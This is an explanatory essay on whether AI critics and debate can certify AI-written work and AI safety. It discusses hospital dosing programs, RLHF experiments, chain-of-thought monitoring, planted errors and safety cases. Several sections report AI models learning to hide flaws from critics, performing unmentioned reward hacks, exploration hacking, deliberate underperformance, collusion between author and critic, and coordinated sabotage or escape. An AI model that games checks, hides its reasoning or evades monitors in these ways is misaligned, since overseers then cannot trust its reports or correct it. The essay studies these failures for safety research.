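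Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people get used to answering "nothing there" too quickly and catch many of their mistakes if they can correct their last answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, ran an experiment with 60 people and blamed lapses of attention. Both explanations concern human habits, so model judges may not have the same weakness.

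*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to keep searchers from missing rare targets, including having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done. An overseer could copy this by regularly giving the judge programs with known flaws, but the searchers in that experiment also raised more false alarms.

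The effect may not be the same size when a judge checks objections to a program as when someone looks for knives in X-ray images. But valid objections can be rare even when flaws are common, if most of the critics' reports are false alarms. At curl, fewer than 1 in 20 reports described a real bug, and a maintainer who has just dismissed 19 may be too quick to dismiss the next. The hospital's judge is better protected against this mistake, because entering the newborn's record displays the double dose whether or not the judge expected it.

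## What changes when an AI is trained to survive critique?

In most experiments so far, the author had not been trained on the critic's feedback. But developers also use critics in training, rewarding an answer if nobody confirms a flaw in it. This changes the kinds of flaws the author produces.

1. The author writes many answers, and a critic examines each one.
2. Training makes the author more likely to write answers like the ones that survived and less likely to write answers like the ones that the judge rejected.
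3. Flaws that the critic can see become rare. Flaws that it misses earn the same reward as sound work, so training does nothing to remove them.
4. The critic therefore catches a shrinking share of the flaws that are left.

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 dosing programs, and 100 of them are flawed. The critic always finds errors in unit conversion, which affect 80 of the flawed programs. It always misses bugs that appear only when two nurses place orders at the same time, which affect the other 20. Training then removes nine tenths of the flaws that the critic can detect, which could happen in more than one way.

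| | Before training | After training, if the author fixes the flaws | After training, if the author hides some of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound programs | 900 | 972 | 940 |
| Flaws the critic sees | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| Flaws the critic misses | 20 | 20 | 52 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 29% | 13% |
| Accepted programs that are flawed | 2.2% | 2.0% | 5.2% |

If the author learns to convert units correctly, the programs get much better, but the detection rate falls from 80% to 29% even though the critic is as skilled as before. The author might instead learn to convert units correctly only for the weights the critic usually tries. In the last column, this happens with 32 programs. An accepted program is then more than twice as likely to be flawed as before training.

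The critic rejects eight programs in either case, so the hospital can't tell which has happened. If it still trusts the 80% detection rate it measured before training, it will infer from the eight rejections that ten programs were flawed and two remain among the 992 accepted. The real number remaining is 20 or 52. The formula for the chance of a remaining flaw still works, but only with the current detection rate.

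Even without training, an AI that can keep trying until the critic finds nothing can end up selecting wrong answers that the critic misses. Suppose an AI cannot solve a problem and submits 50 wrong answers. If the critic has an independent 96% chance of catching each one, there is an 87% chance that at least one gets through.

### Training on human approval

Some of the clearest evidence comes from an experiment with human reviewers. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models with rewards that imitated human judgement, then had people check answers the models gave before and after training. Thirty-five freelancers checked answers to questions about a long passage, which they could consult,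 and had three minutes per answer. Ten students checked solutions to programming problems and had ten minutes per program, which they could run on inputs of their choice.

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved many more of their wrong answers:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
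| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general ratings of chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programming task is close to refutation-only critique, because the students looked for an input on which the program failed. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Before training, a wrong program typically failed a student's first test. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests, which the model had never seen. The wrong programs also became harder to read, which left the students more dependent on testing.

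The students' detection rate on these programs fell from about 70% to 52%, even though they spent slightly longer on each program after training and wrote slightly more tests.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. The damage therefore came from the gap between what the reward measured and what was true. The models were tiny compared with current ones and the reviewers had little time, so the effect may differ in size with a strong AI critic. Such a critic would leave a smaller gap, but a more capable author might also be better at finding it.

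### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of reward hacking, or earning reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, wording about hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

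Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the 26% rise is in the number of hacks, then every 100 hacks at the start, including 11 silent ones, had become 126 by the end, including about 46 silent ones.

This was one small run, and it did not contribute to any model Google released. The best evidence that the penalty was responsible is that wording about hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning.

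OpenAI had reported a similar pattern in 2025. *CoT Monitoring* describes how OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o read the reasoning (or "chain of thought") of a stronger model and added the results to the stronger model's reward. Light training of this kind produced more capable and better-behaved models. Under strong pressure, however, models can learn to hide their intent and keep misbehaving, according to Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating*. Developers also train against a model's reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview exposed the model's reasoning to the reward, and that this was at least the second such incident at Anthropic.

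Critique of an answer is harder to evade than a penalty on reasoning. The Google model could avoid the penalty by leaving something out of its reasoning, but a bug stays in a dosing program whether or not the author mentions it. The author has to change the program to hide the bug from a critic who runs it. Google's figures therefore can't show how quickly training would hide flaws in answers. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues is a closer comparison.

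The resemblance is greater when the critic uses the author's written reasoning to decide where to look. A note such as "skipping the unit conversion, since no test covers it" shows the critic where to find the bug. If training teaches the author to omit such notes, the critic will find fewer bugs even though the code is the same.

*Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Google as saying that it usually avoids training directly against its monitors so that they stay informative. An overseer could similarly train the author against one critic and reserve another for measurement. If the reserved critic caught 80% of the flaws that the training critic misses, it would find 16 of the 20 in the dosing example. But if it, like the training critic, never tried two simultaneous orders, it would find none. The reserved critic also stops being independent if the developer keeps adjusting the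 training until that critic raises no objections.

### Training the critic as well

So far the critic has stayed the same while the author learned, but developers can train critics too. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for mathematical proofs, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe. Their critic lists the problems in a proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. Experts scored a sample of proofs in the same way, and the critic's reward was

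1 − |critic's score − expert's score|

Under this reward, the critic could earn full marks by matching an expert's score of 0 for a flawed proof, even if the flaw it described did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model, called a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. They multiplied the critic's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the critic's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. But because the critic was trained to raise these same ratings, it may have learned to exploit the meta-verifier's weaknesses.

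The author then trained on the critic's scores. As its proofs improved, their remaining errors became harder to find, and the critic needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues produced these automatically. The critic reviewed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every report of a flaw. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough reports, the proof received the lowest score they supported. If it confirmed none, the proof was labelled correct. Shao and colleagues discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

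Here, refutation-only critique determines which proofs are labelled correct in the training data. If every review misses the same flaw, training will teach the next critic to accept proofs with that flaw. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels completely replaced human ones. Shao and colleagues report that, in spot checks, the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement.

They also tested the system under heavy selection. For each hard problem, the model started with 64 proofs and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, until one passed all 64 of its reviews. The same model wrote and reviewed the proofs. Experts graded the highest-scoring proofs and found that the model solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The proofs of fully solved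 problems had passed all 64 reviews. When the model failed to solve a problem, it usually identified real faults in its own attempt.

This is good evidence that an author can train against a critic without making the critic's approval worthless. But the model fully solved only 20 problems across three competitions. Even if experts had confirmed every proof that passed all its reviews, 20 successes would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%.

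Training can also improve the judge, as it did in OSVERIFY, the proof-checking system described earlier. Nie and colleagues trained the judge on flawed proofs whose errors had been labeled by a model that could see a correct solution. Nobody has such a solution for an open problem, so training helps there only if what the judge learns from solved problems carries over.

### Improving an answer and certifying it

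A critic can help an author improve its answers even when the critic's approval is weak evidence that they are correct. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, a weaker model criticise the answer, and the strong model revise it. On a test of following instructions, this raised the share of correct answers from 61.6% to 72.1%. Gains on reasoning were smaller. On 60 competition maths problems, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, which is only two more problems solved. The critic could solve just 40% of the 60 problems alone. The comparison did not test revision without a critique, so part of the improvement may have come from having a second try.

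Much of the benefit came from general advice. When the strong model had 16 attempts at each instruction-following task, at least one was correct 77.8% of the time without critiques and 90.8% with a separate critique of each attempt. Reusing one randomly chosen critique for all 16 attempts still gave 88.5%. Advice such as "check the boundary cases" can help an author, but it is too vague to refute anything. The judge therefore learns little when a critic that mostly gives such advice reports no specific flaw.

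Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer as it would after seeing a useful critique, and its performance improved over successive rounds. They kept a critique for this training only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct, so the method needed a way other than the critiques to tell which answers were correct.

The difference matters to an overseer judging a single answer. After revision, 28% of the strong model's answers to the instruction-following tasks were still wrong, and the procedure did not identify which ones. In the dosing example, too, training could cut the share of flawed programs from 10% to 2.8% while making the critic's silence weaker evidence that any particular program is free of flaws. The hospital benefits from the better author, but it needs a separate measurement to know how much the author has improved.

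### When looking for errors does not pay

A better author can also weaken the critic's incentive to look for errors. In outsourced computation, this is called the verifier's dilemma. Loi Luu and colleagues coined the term in a 2015 study of cryptocurrencies, where computers on a network are supposed to check one another's work but earn their money from other tasks. If errors are rare, a participant who skips the checks saves effort and seldom loses anything.

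Suppose a critic spends $100 checking each program and earns $2,000 for each confirmed flaw. Before the AI that writes the programs was trained to survive critique, the critic found a flaw in 8% of them, so an average check earned $160. After the training, it finds a flaw in 0.8%, so an average check earns $16, less than it costs. A critic that responds to money will stop checking and report no flaws.

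If critics stop, the author no longer has a reason to be careful, and flaws return until checking pays again. With a critic that catches 80% of flaws, the break-even point is where

flaw rate × 0.8 × $2,000 = $100

which gives a flaw rate of 6.25%. A reward for each flaw can't by itself keep flaws much rarer than this. To make checking worthwhile when one program in 10,000 is flawed, the hospital would have to offer $1.25 million per flaw.

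Training can create the same problem for an AI critic, even if money doesn't motivate it. If only 1% of the training examples are flawed and the critic is rewarded for correct verdicts, it can be right 99% of the time by always answering "no flaw".

### Planted errors

An overseer can restore the critic's incentive to check by planting errors that the critic can't distinguish from real ones. If one program in ten contains a planted flaw, and the critic catches 80% of those, an average check earns the critic about $174 even after the author has improved. Truebit, a system for outsourced computation that Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner proposed in 2017, works on this principle. It occasionally requires the party doing the computation to submit a wrong answer, and pays a large reward to whoever catches it. The hospital would need a reliable record of its planted errors so that it never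 installed one by mistake.

Planted errors also provide a running estimate of the critic's detection rate. If the critic catches 40 of 50, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 90%. A sudden drop could mean the critic has crashed or stopped searching. In the 1970s, the software engineer Harlan Mills proposed that programmers use this method, called error seeding, to estimate how many real bugs remain. If the critic has also found eight real flaws, dividing eight by 80% gives an estimated total of ten, so about two should remain undetected.

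That is the same wrong answer the hospital reached by trusting its old measurement. If the planted errors are mistakes in unit conversion, the critic will keep catching at least 80% of them after the author has stopped making such mistakes. The estimate doesn't measure how well the critic catches bugs that occur only with two simultaneous orders, because nobody planted any.

Wen and colleagues found that a detector that reads a model's internal activity can catch deliberate flaws but miss natural ones. In earlier work, this kind of detector had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model trained to write them when a certain trigger appeared (it scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%). On the wrong programs that arose naturally from Wen and colleagues' own training, a similar detector did little better than guessing. Although the detector was not a critic reading code, its success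 on deliberate flaws would still have given an overseer false confidence.

People may also fail to imagine the errors that an AI makes. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which discusses the same selection pressure on AI-written safety research, gives the example of an AI agent that builds a test for deceptive behaviour and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test could infer the test's purpose from the name. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, and so unlikely to plant it.

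Planted errors are more realistic if they come from the current author. An overseer can collect flaws that the critic missed but were found later, and plant them in new programs. The overseer can also reward a copy of the author for writing flaws that the critic misses. The overseer has to repeat this after each round of training, because training changes both the author and the critic.

A random audit avoids the question of resemblance. The overseer checks a random sample of accepted conclusions with a slower, more reliable method than the critic's. If all 300 in a sample are sound, the overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of accepted conclusions are flawed, whatever kind of flaw the author now makes. That would be enough for the hospital if a pharmacist rechecked every dose. Without the pharmacist, the hospital would need about 30,000 audits and would have to repeat them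 whenever the author's training changed.

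## Can critique support the claim that an AI system is safe?

A hospital that doubts a dosing program it has accepted can run the program and check the doses. No comparable audit can show that a new AI system is safe to use inside the company that built it. Safe here means that the system will not use its access to cause a disaster, and the decisive test would be to give it a real chance to cause one and see whether it does.

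Researchers therefore test substitutes. They stage situations in which a model would benefit from lying, look for signs of deceit in a model's internal activity, and build small models with known defects to see whether their methods detect those defects. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about situations outside the tests. Experts can reasonably disagree even about whether one lie in a staged test refutes the claim that the system is safe.

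Mistakes are also harder to correct than in most sciences, where, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, later work exposes errors of judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments forced them to give the idea up. A company that wrongly accepts a dangerous AI system may not get the chance to correct its mistake, because the system could do irreversible harm before anyone notices. The probability of error, p, is therefore tolerable only if it is tiny, and nobody can safely collect the failures needed to estimate it.

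### Safety cases and their doubts

Engineers in other industries also have to justify a system before they can observe its worst failures, and they do so with a safety case, the structured argument described at the start. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British regulators formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, and other industries now use them for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

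A safety case divides its main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence, such as a test result or a proof. The claim "This program will not cause an overdose in our hospital" might depend on three others: the program never exceeds the limit it is given, the table of limits is right, and nurses enter weights in the unit the program expects. A defeater is a possible fact that would undermine part of the argument, such as that the test machine was running old code.

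Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, object that many safety cases for AI amount to a developer testing a finished system and reporting no problems. They contrast this with aircraft engines, whose engineers make decisions throughout the design to reduce the chance of harm. An engine's safety case records those decisions along with the tests, rather than relying only on the fact that test planes have not crashed. A safety case built only on tests that found no problems is still refutation-only critique. They also warn of "paper safety", in which the document is used only to approve a decision without scrutinizing it.

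In the early 2010s, John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed a method they called eliminative argumentation. It follows Francis Bacon's idea that confidence in a claim should grow as people eliminate reasons to doubt it, and not simply as favourable examples accumulate. In one of their examples, the fact that a lamp lit yesterday is weak evidence that it will light now. It is more useful to list what could stop it, such as a burnt-out bulb or a dead socket, and rule out each in turn. A reviewer should also doubt the evidence (the bulb tester may be faulty) and the inference (a good bulb will not light if it is loose).

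If reviewers have identified twelve doubts and eliminated nine, Goodenough and his colleagues record their confidence as 9|12. This is a count, not a 75% probability, because one of the three remaining doubts may matter more than the other eleven combined. Unlike in refutation-only critique, a doubt that nobody can confirm still counts until somebody produces evidence against it.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby went further in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), asking for a positive argument as well as a search for defeaters. Wherever possible, the smaller claims must logically imply the larger one, so that any remaining doubt concerns the evidence or a stated assumption. Evidence counts for more if it would have been unlikely had the claim been false, which is close to Mayo's demand for severe tests. The case is finished when reviewers can think of no credible new information that would change the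 decision, and have recorded any remaining doubts and judged them tolerable.

### When the list is long enough

A score of 12|12 means that somebody has answered all 12 doubts that were raised, but it gives no information about doubts that nobody raised. Software engineers can estimate how many problems remain unfound using a method borrowed from biologists, who estimate fish populations by marking some fish, releasing them and counting how many marked fish appear in the next catch.

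Two teams list doubts without conferring. The first lists 20 and the second lists 25, with 10 doubts on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's doubts, so it probably finds about half of all doubts, which suggests a total of 50. Together the teams found 35, which leaves about 15 still missing.

The estimate assumes that the teams search independently. If they think alike, all 20 of the first team's doubts might appear on the second team's list. The same calculation then gives a total of 25, which suggests that the teams missed nothing. Two AI critics with a shared blind spot would produce this reassuring result however many doubts they both missed.

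The hospital could avoid relying on the list by fitting every infusion pump with a mechanical stop that prevents it from delivering more than the limit. The software might still contain bugs nobody has imagined, but they couldn't cause an overdose through a pump whose stop works. Reviewers would then need to examine one simple device and confirm that no dose can bypass it. A list of doubts is most credible when its completeness follows from how the system is built, and showing this requires positive evidence about the design.

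### A safety case based on debate

Marie Buhl and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute used both a constrained design and a search for defeaters in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They imagined a company using a slightly superhuman AI for AI research. The danger they considered in most detail was sabotage by the AI, such as faking experimental results.

In their design, one copy of the system advises the company's researchers but cannot run code. Another copy works in a datacentre with no outside connection. The researchers send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the datacentre. If the datacentre really is sealed, the working copy can affect the world only by escaping, sending out a misleading paper, or sending out hidden malicious code.

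The argument that the system is safe in this setting has four parts:

1. Training has taught the system to play a debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays small while the system is in use.
4. In this setting, so few wrong answers cannot cause unacceptable harm.

This is the best available case that critique can support a claim of safety. Critique is used in training to make honesty the most rewarding strategy, and the system must be used where the remaining errors are tolerable. The overseer's confidence comes from a positive argument for why the critic would usually expose a lie, not from the critic's failure to find a flaw in a particular answer. But each part of this case depends on premises that researchers can't yet fully support.

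The second part fails if a dishonest author can win with an obfuscated argument, one whose error neither side can locate. Buhl and colleagues planned to use prover-estimator debate, in which the critic gives probabilities instead of having to find the false step. That method works only for stable arguments, and they left blank the space for evidence that the relevant arguments are stable. They expected an unstable question to produce no answer, which would make the system less useful but not less safe. They also noted that the method does not stop an author from changing the meaning of a word such as "reliable" from one subclaim to the next. A person who judges only the last subclaim would not see the switch. Irving, who co-wrote both the safety case and the debate method, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that there is still no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

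The first part needs what Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee. Training can reward only the strategies that a model tries, so a critic could protect a certain kind of lie by never using the objection that exposes it. This is called exploration hacking. The critic's scores would level off, just as they would if it had mastered the game. One possible test is to hold one player fixed and train its opponent harder. If the fixed player's score barely falls, the opponent probably had no strong unused strategy.

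One advantage is that nobody has to define or detect "scheming". The overseer only has to show that the model is not passing up large rewards, which is a clearer task. However, exploring more thoroughly helps only if the reward favours the truth. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to obtain a robust guarantee, which they described as a major gap, and they expected it to require new techniques for examining a model's internals.

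The human judgements behind the reward must also be good enough. Random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones do not. People could not judge all the debates, so a model would imitate them, and it could distort their views or even collude with the system in training. Developers could check people's verdicts against known answers in mathematics, but people who judge mathematics well may do worse on questions with no agreed answer. Buhl and colleagues expected good human input to be among the hardest requirements to meet.

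The third part is to continue training after release, because the system may meet unfamiliar questions or may have behaved well in training only in order to be released. Developers use debate to score every answer and action, and they retrain the system at regular intervals. A separate checking model also debates each finished paper several times, and the researchers use the paper only if it passes every time. Repeating the debate, like adding critics, does not help against a false paper that passes because of a blind spot shared by all the debates.

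The fourth part assumes, pessimistically, that every remaining error is as harmful as possible. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in each run, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and effective sabotage takes ten bad actions in one run. If errors occur independently, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in ten million. But a system that chose when to make errors could take no bad actions in nine runs and ten in the tenth, with the same average error rate. Retraining would stop this only if debate caught the bad actions. Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop the system from spreading a plan over several runs, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating, because each can predict what the others will do.

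The safety case is itself an argument that holds only if all four of its parts are true. If each part is 95% likely, the chance that all four are true could be as low as 80%. To be sure the total doubt is below 1 in 10,000, an overseer would need the doubt about each part to average less than 1 in 40,000. Buhl and colleagues concluded that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They suggested adding independent arguments based on the system's behaviour and internals, so that the conclusion would not depend on a single chain of reasoning.

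Their argument also fails when a few bad actions could cause a catastrophe, as is probably true of the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hoped that a well-contained early system could do the research needed to make later systems safe. People would then have to decide whether to trust that research.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

Three of the four researchers behind the debate-based safety case joined Aleksandr Bowkis in 2026 to examine that hope. In "Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think", they assume that the AI doing the research is *not* trying to deceive anyone. The AI works with people to estimate the probability that the next, more capable AI is secretly pursuing its own goals. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could survive extensive checking and still be catastrophically wrong.

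Part of the problem is that safety research depends on judgements that people get systematically wrong. Suppose an experiment shows that a method removes dishonesty from a small model that researchers deliberately made dishonest. Researchers must then decide how much this reveals about a much more capable model whose dishonesty, if it has any, arose by itself. A critic who thinks the experiment is irrelevant has no counterexample to offer, so the judge must weigh one opinion against another.

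Debate can split a large question into smaller ones, but some of those will also be of this kind. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting still helps if people judge the smaller questions better than the original, but they consider it an open question how often that is true in safety research. If people consistently overrate a certain kind of experiment, training on their approval will also favour AI researchers that produce it.

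The other part of the problem arises even when each piece of research is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that the next AI is not scheming. All ten assume the same theory of how AI models behave, for instance that training mainly selects and refines one of the characters a model learned to imitate from human writing. Critics check each paper's code, statistics and reasoning and find nothing wrong.

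Suppose that before anyone wrote the ten papers, there was a 20% chance that the AI was scheming. Each paper reports a test that an honest AI always passes, and the AI passes all ten. If the theory is right, a scheming AI has a 50% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. If the theory is wrong, the tests measure the wrong signs and a scheming AI passes them all.

Someone who treats the papers as independent evidence will conclude that the risk has fallen to about 1 in 4,100, but allowing a 5% chance that the theory is wrong puts it at about 1 in 80, roughly 50 times higher.

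| Tests passed | Chance of scheming if the theory is certain | Chance of scheming if there is a 5% chance the theory is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 11.6% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 1.3% |
| 100 | practically zero | 1.2% |

If the theory is wrong, the papers provide no information and the chance is still 20%. Ninety more papers of the same kind would hardly help even a reader who allowed for that possibility. But a single study that tested the theory and cut the chance that it is wrong from 5% to 0.5% would reduce the risk to about 0.15%.

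Critics can therefore help if somebody knows about the shared assumption and gives it to them as a separate claim to attack. Bowkis and colleagues describe several ways hidden connections can arise. AIs doing research may be copies of one model, human reviewers share biases, and whole fields rely on the same methods. Comparing papers two at a time may not reveal these connections, because three papers can be dependent as a group even when no two of them are.

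Connections can also appear suddenly. If the next AI learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that ruled out this ability fails at once. A reviewer could reduce the number of connections by relying on a few important papers, but if an AI chose those papers, the reviewer would have to trust it to choose well.

Existing debate methods do not solve this. They usually break a conclusion into parts, with an agreed rule for recombining them. In a safety assessment, each part is a probability, and the right way to combine the probabilities depends on connections between them that nobody fully knows. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using Bayesian networks, which diagram how uncertain claims depend on one another, as existing work on safety cases does. They also propose having AI replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings, so that people have less evidence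 to combine.

Their argument is about what could go wrong, and it does not measure how strongly real safety papers depend on one another. But it shows that counting papers that survived critique can give a badly misleading answer. An overseer who does not know how the papers are connected cannot soundly infer a value for p from their survival.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, at a conference called ILIAD III. The 90-minute debate covered scalable oversight in depth. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), they began by stating beliefs they expected each other to reject, and raised or lowered a hand to show how much they disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving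 signalled strong disagreement.

Yudkowsky and Irving are closer on the state of existing methods. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding. Irving told 80,000 Hours that none of the oversight methods in use definitely works at scale, and that nobody can yet prove they would work even in a simplified model. He also wants AI development to slow down now. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether research can supply what is missing.

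Irving worries that all the available evidence comes from systems that people can still supervise. He gives the example of a Go program that trains for so long against an opponent of fixed strength that it learns tricks that beat that opponent, but then loses badly to a stronger one. An AI trained against human judgement could likewise become good at satisfying the judges and bad at the real task. Experiments on today's models may not reveal this, because the models' accuracy drops sharply after a few rounds of adversarial argument, whereas a superintelligent system could keep going. In an online discussion, Irving said that oversight experiments since the original work on obfuscated arguments had been too weak to detect the problem. Their failure to find it is therefore poor evidence that it is absent.

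Irving nevertheless thinks that the outcome may depend on choices people can still make. If an AI behaves well enough when it starts to help supervise its own training, each round might improve its behaviour, but if it starts too far off or the training method is wrong, each round could make it worse. He left the AI Security Institute and co-founded a research organisation, Resolution, partly to find out which methods lead to which outcome. He hopes to prove in simplified models that one method fails and another works. AI could speed up this research because computers can check proofs, but a proof would apply to real systems only if the simplified model captured what matters about them.

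Yudkowsky's earlier writing gives reasons to doubt that a better debate method would be enough. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he argued that people must get alignment right on the first attempt that matters, and that they cannot tell by inspecting a superintelligence's plans whether those plans are good. He also argued that setting AIs against each other stops working once they can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. If the AI author and the AI critic would both gain more from escaping human control than from winning the debate, the critic may not report the flaws it finds.

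An exploration guarantee is meant to rule out collusion by showing that the critic is not giving up rewards it could have earned. If developers could obtain such a guarantee for systems more capable than people, they could answer the objection about collusion, at least during training.

### An outside review

Developers are already publishing arguments that their systems are safe enough to use. In October 2025 Anthropic released a pilot report on sabotage risk, in which it concluded that the risk of its models acting on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe was very low but not entirely negligible. The argument rested largely on the claims that one model, Claude Opus 4, had no consistent, dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without being noticed.

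METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed the report. It agreed that the risk was very low but disputed some of the reasoning and evidence. That position is reasonable when more than one argument supports the conclusion. For example, a reviewer who doubts the evidence about Opus 4's goals can still consider the risk low if the model is incapable of successful sabotage.

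This support weakens as models improve. By November 2026, Christiano was warning that AI systems much better than people at almost everything might be only a year away. According to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he thought risk assessment was probably not mature enough to detect when things started to go wrong. A reviewer who can no longer rely on a model's limitations has to rely on evidence about its goals or on the barriers around it.

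To support a claim that a model can't carry out sabotage undetected, testers can tell it to attempt sabotage and see whether monitors catch it. This is a much more direct test than asking whether the model has dangerous goals. But the model could fail on purpose to appear harmless, so testers also need evidence that it was trying to succeed.
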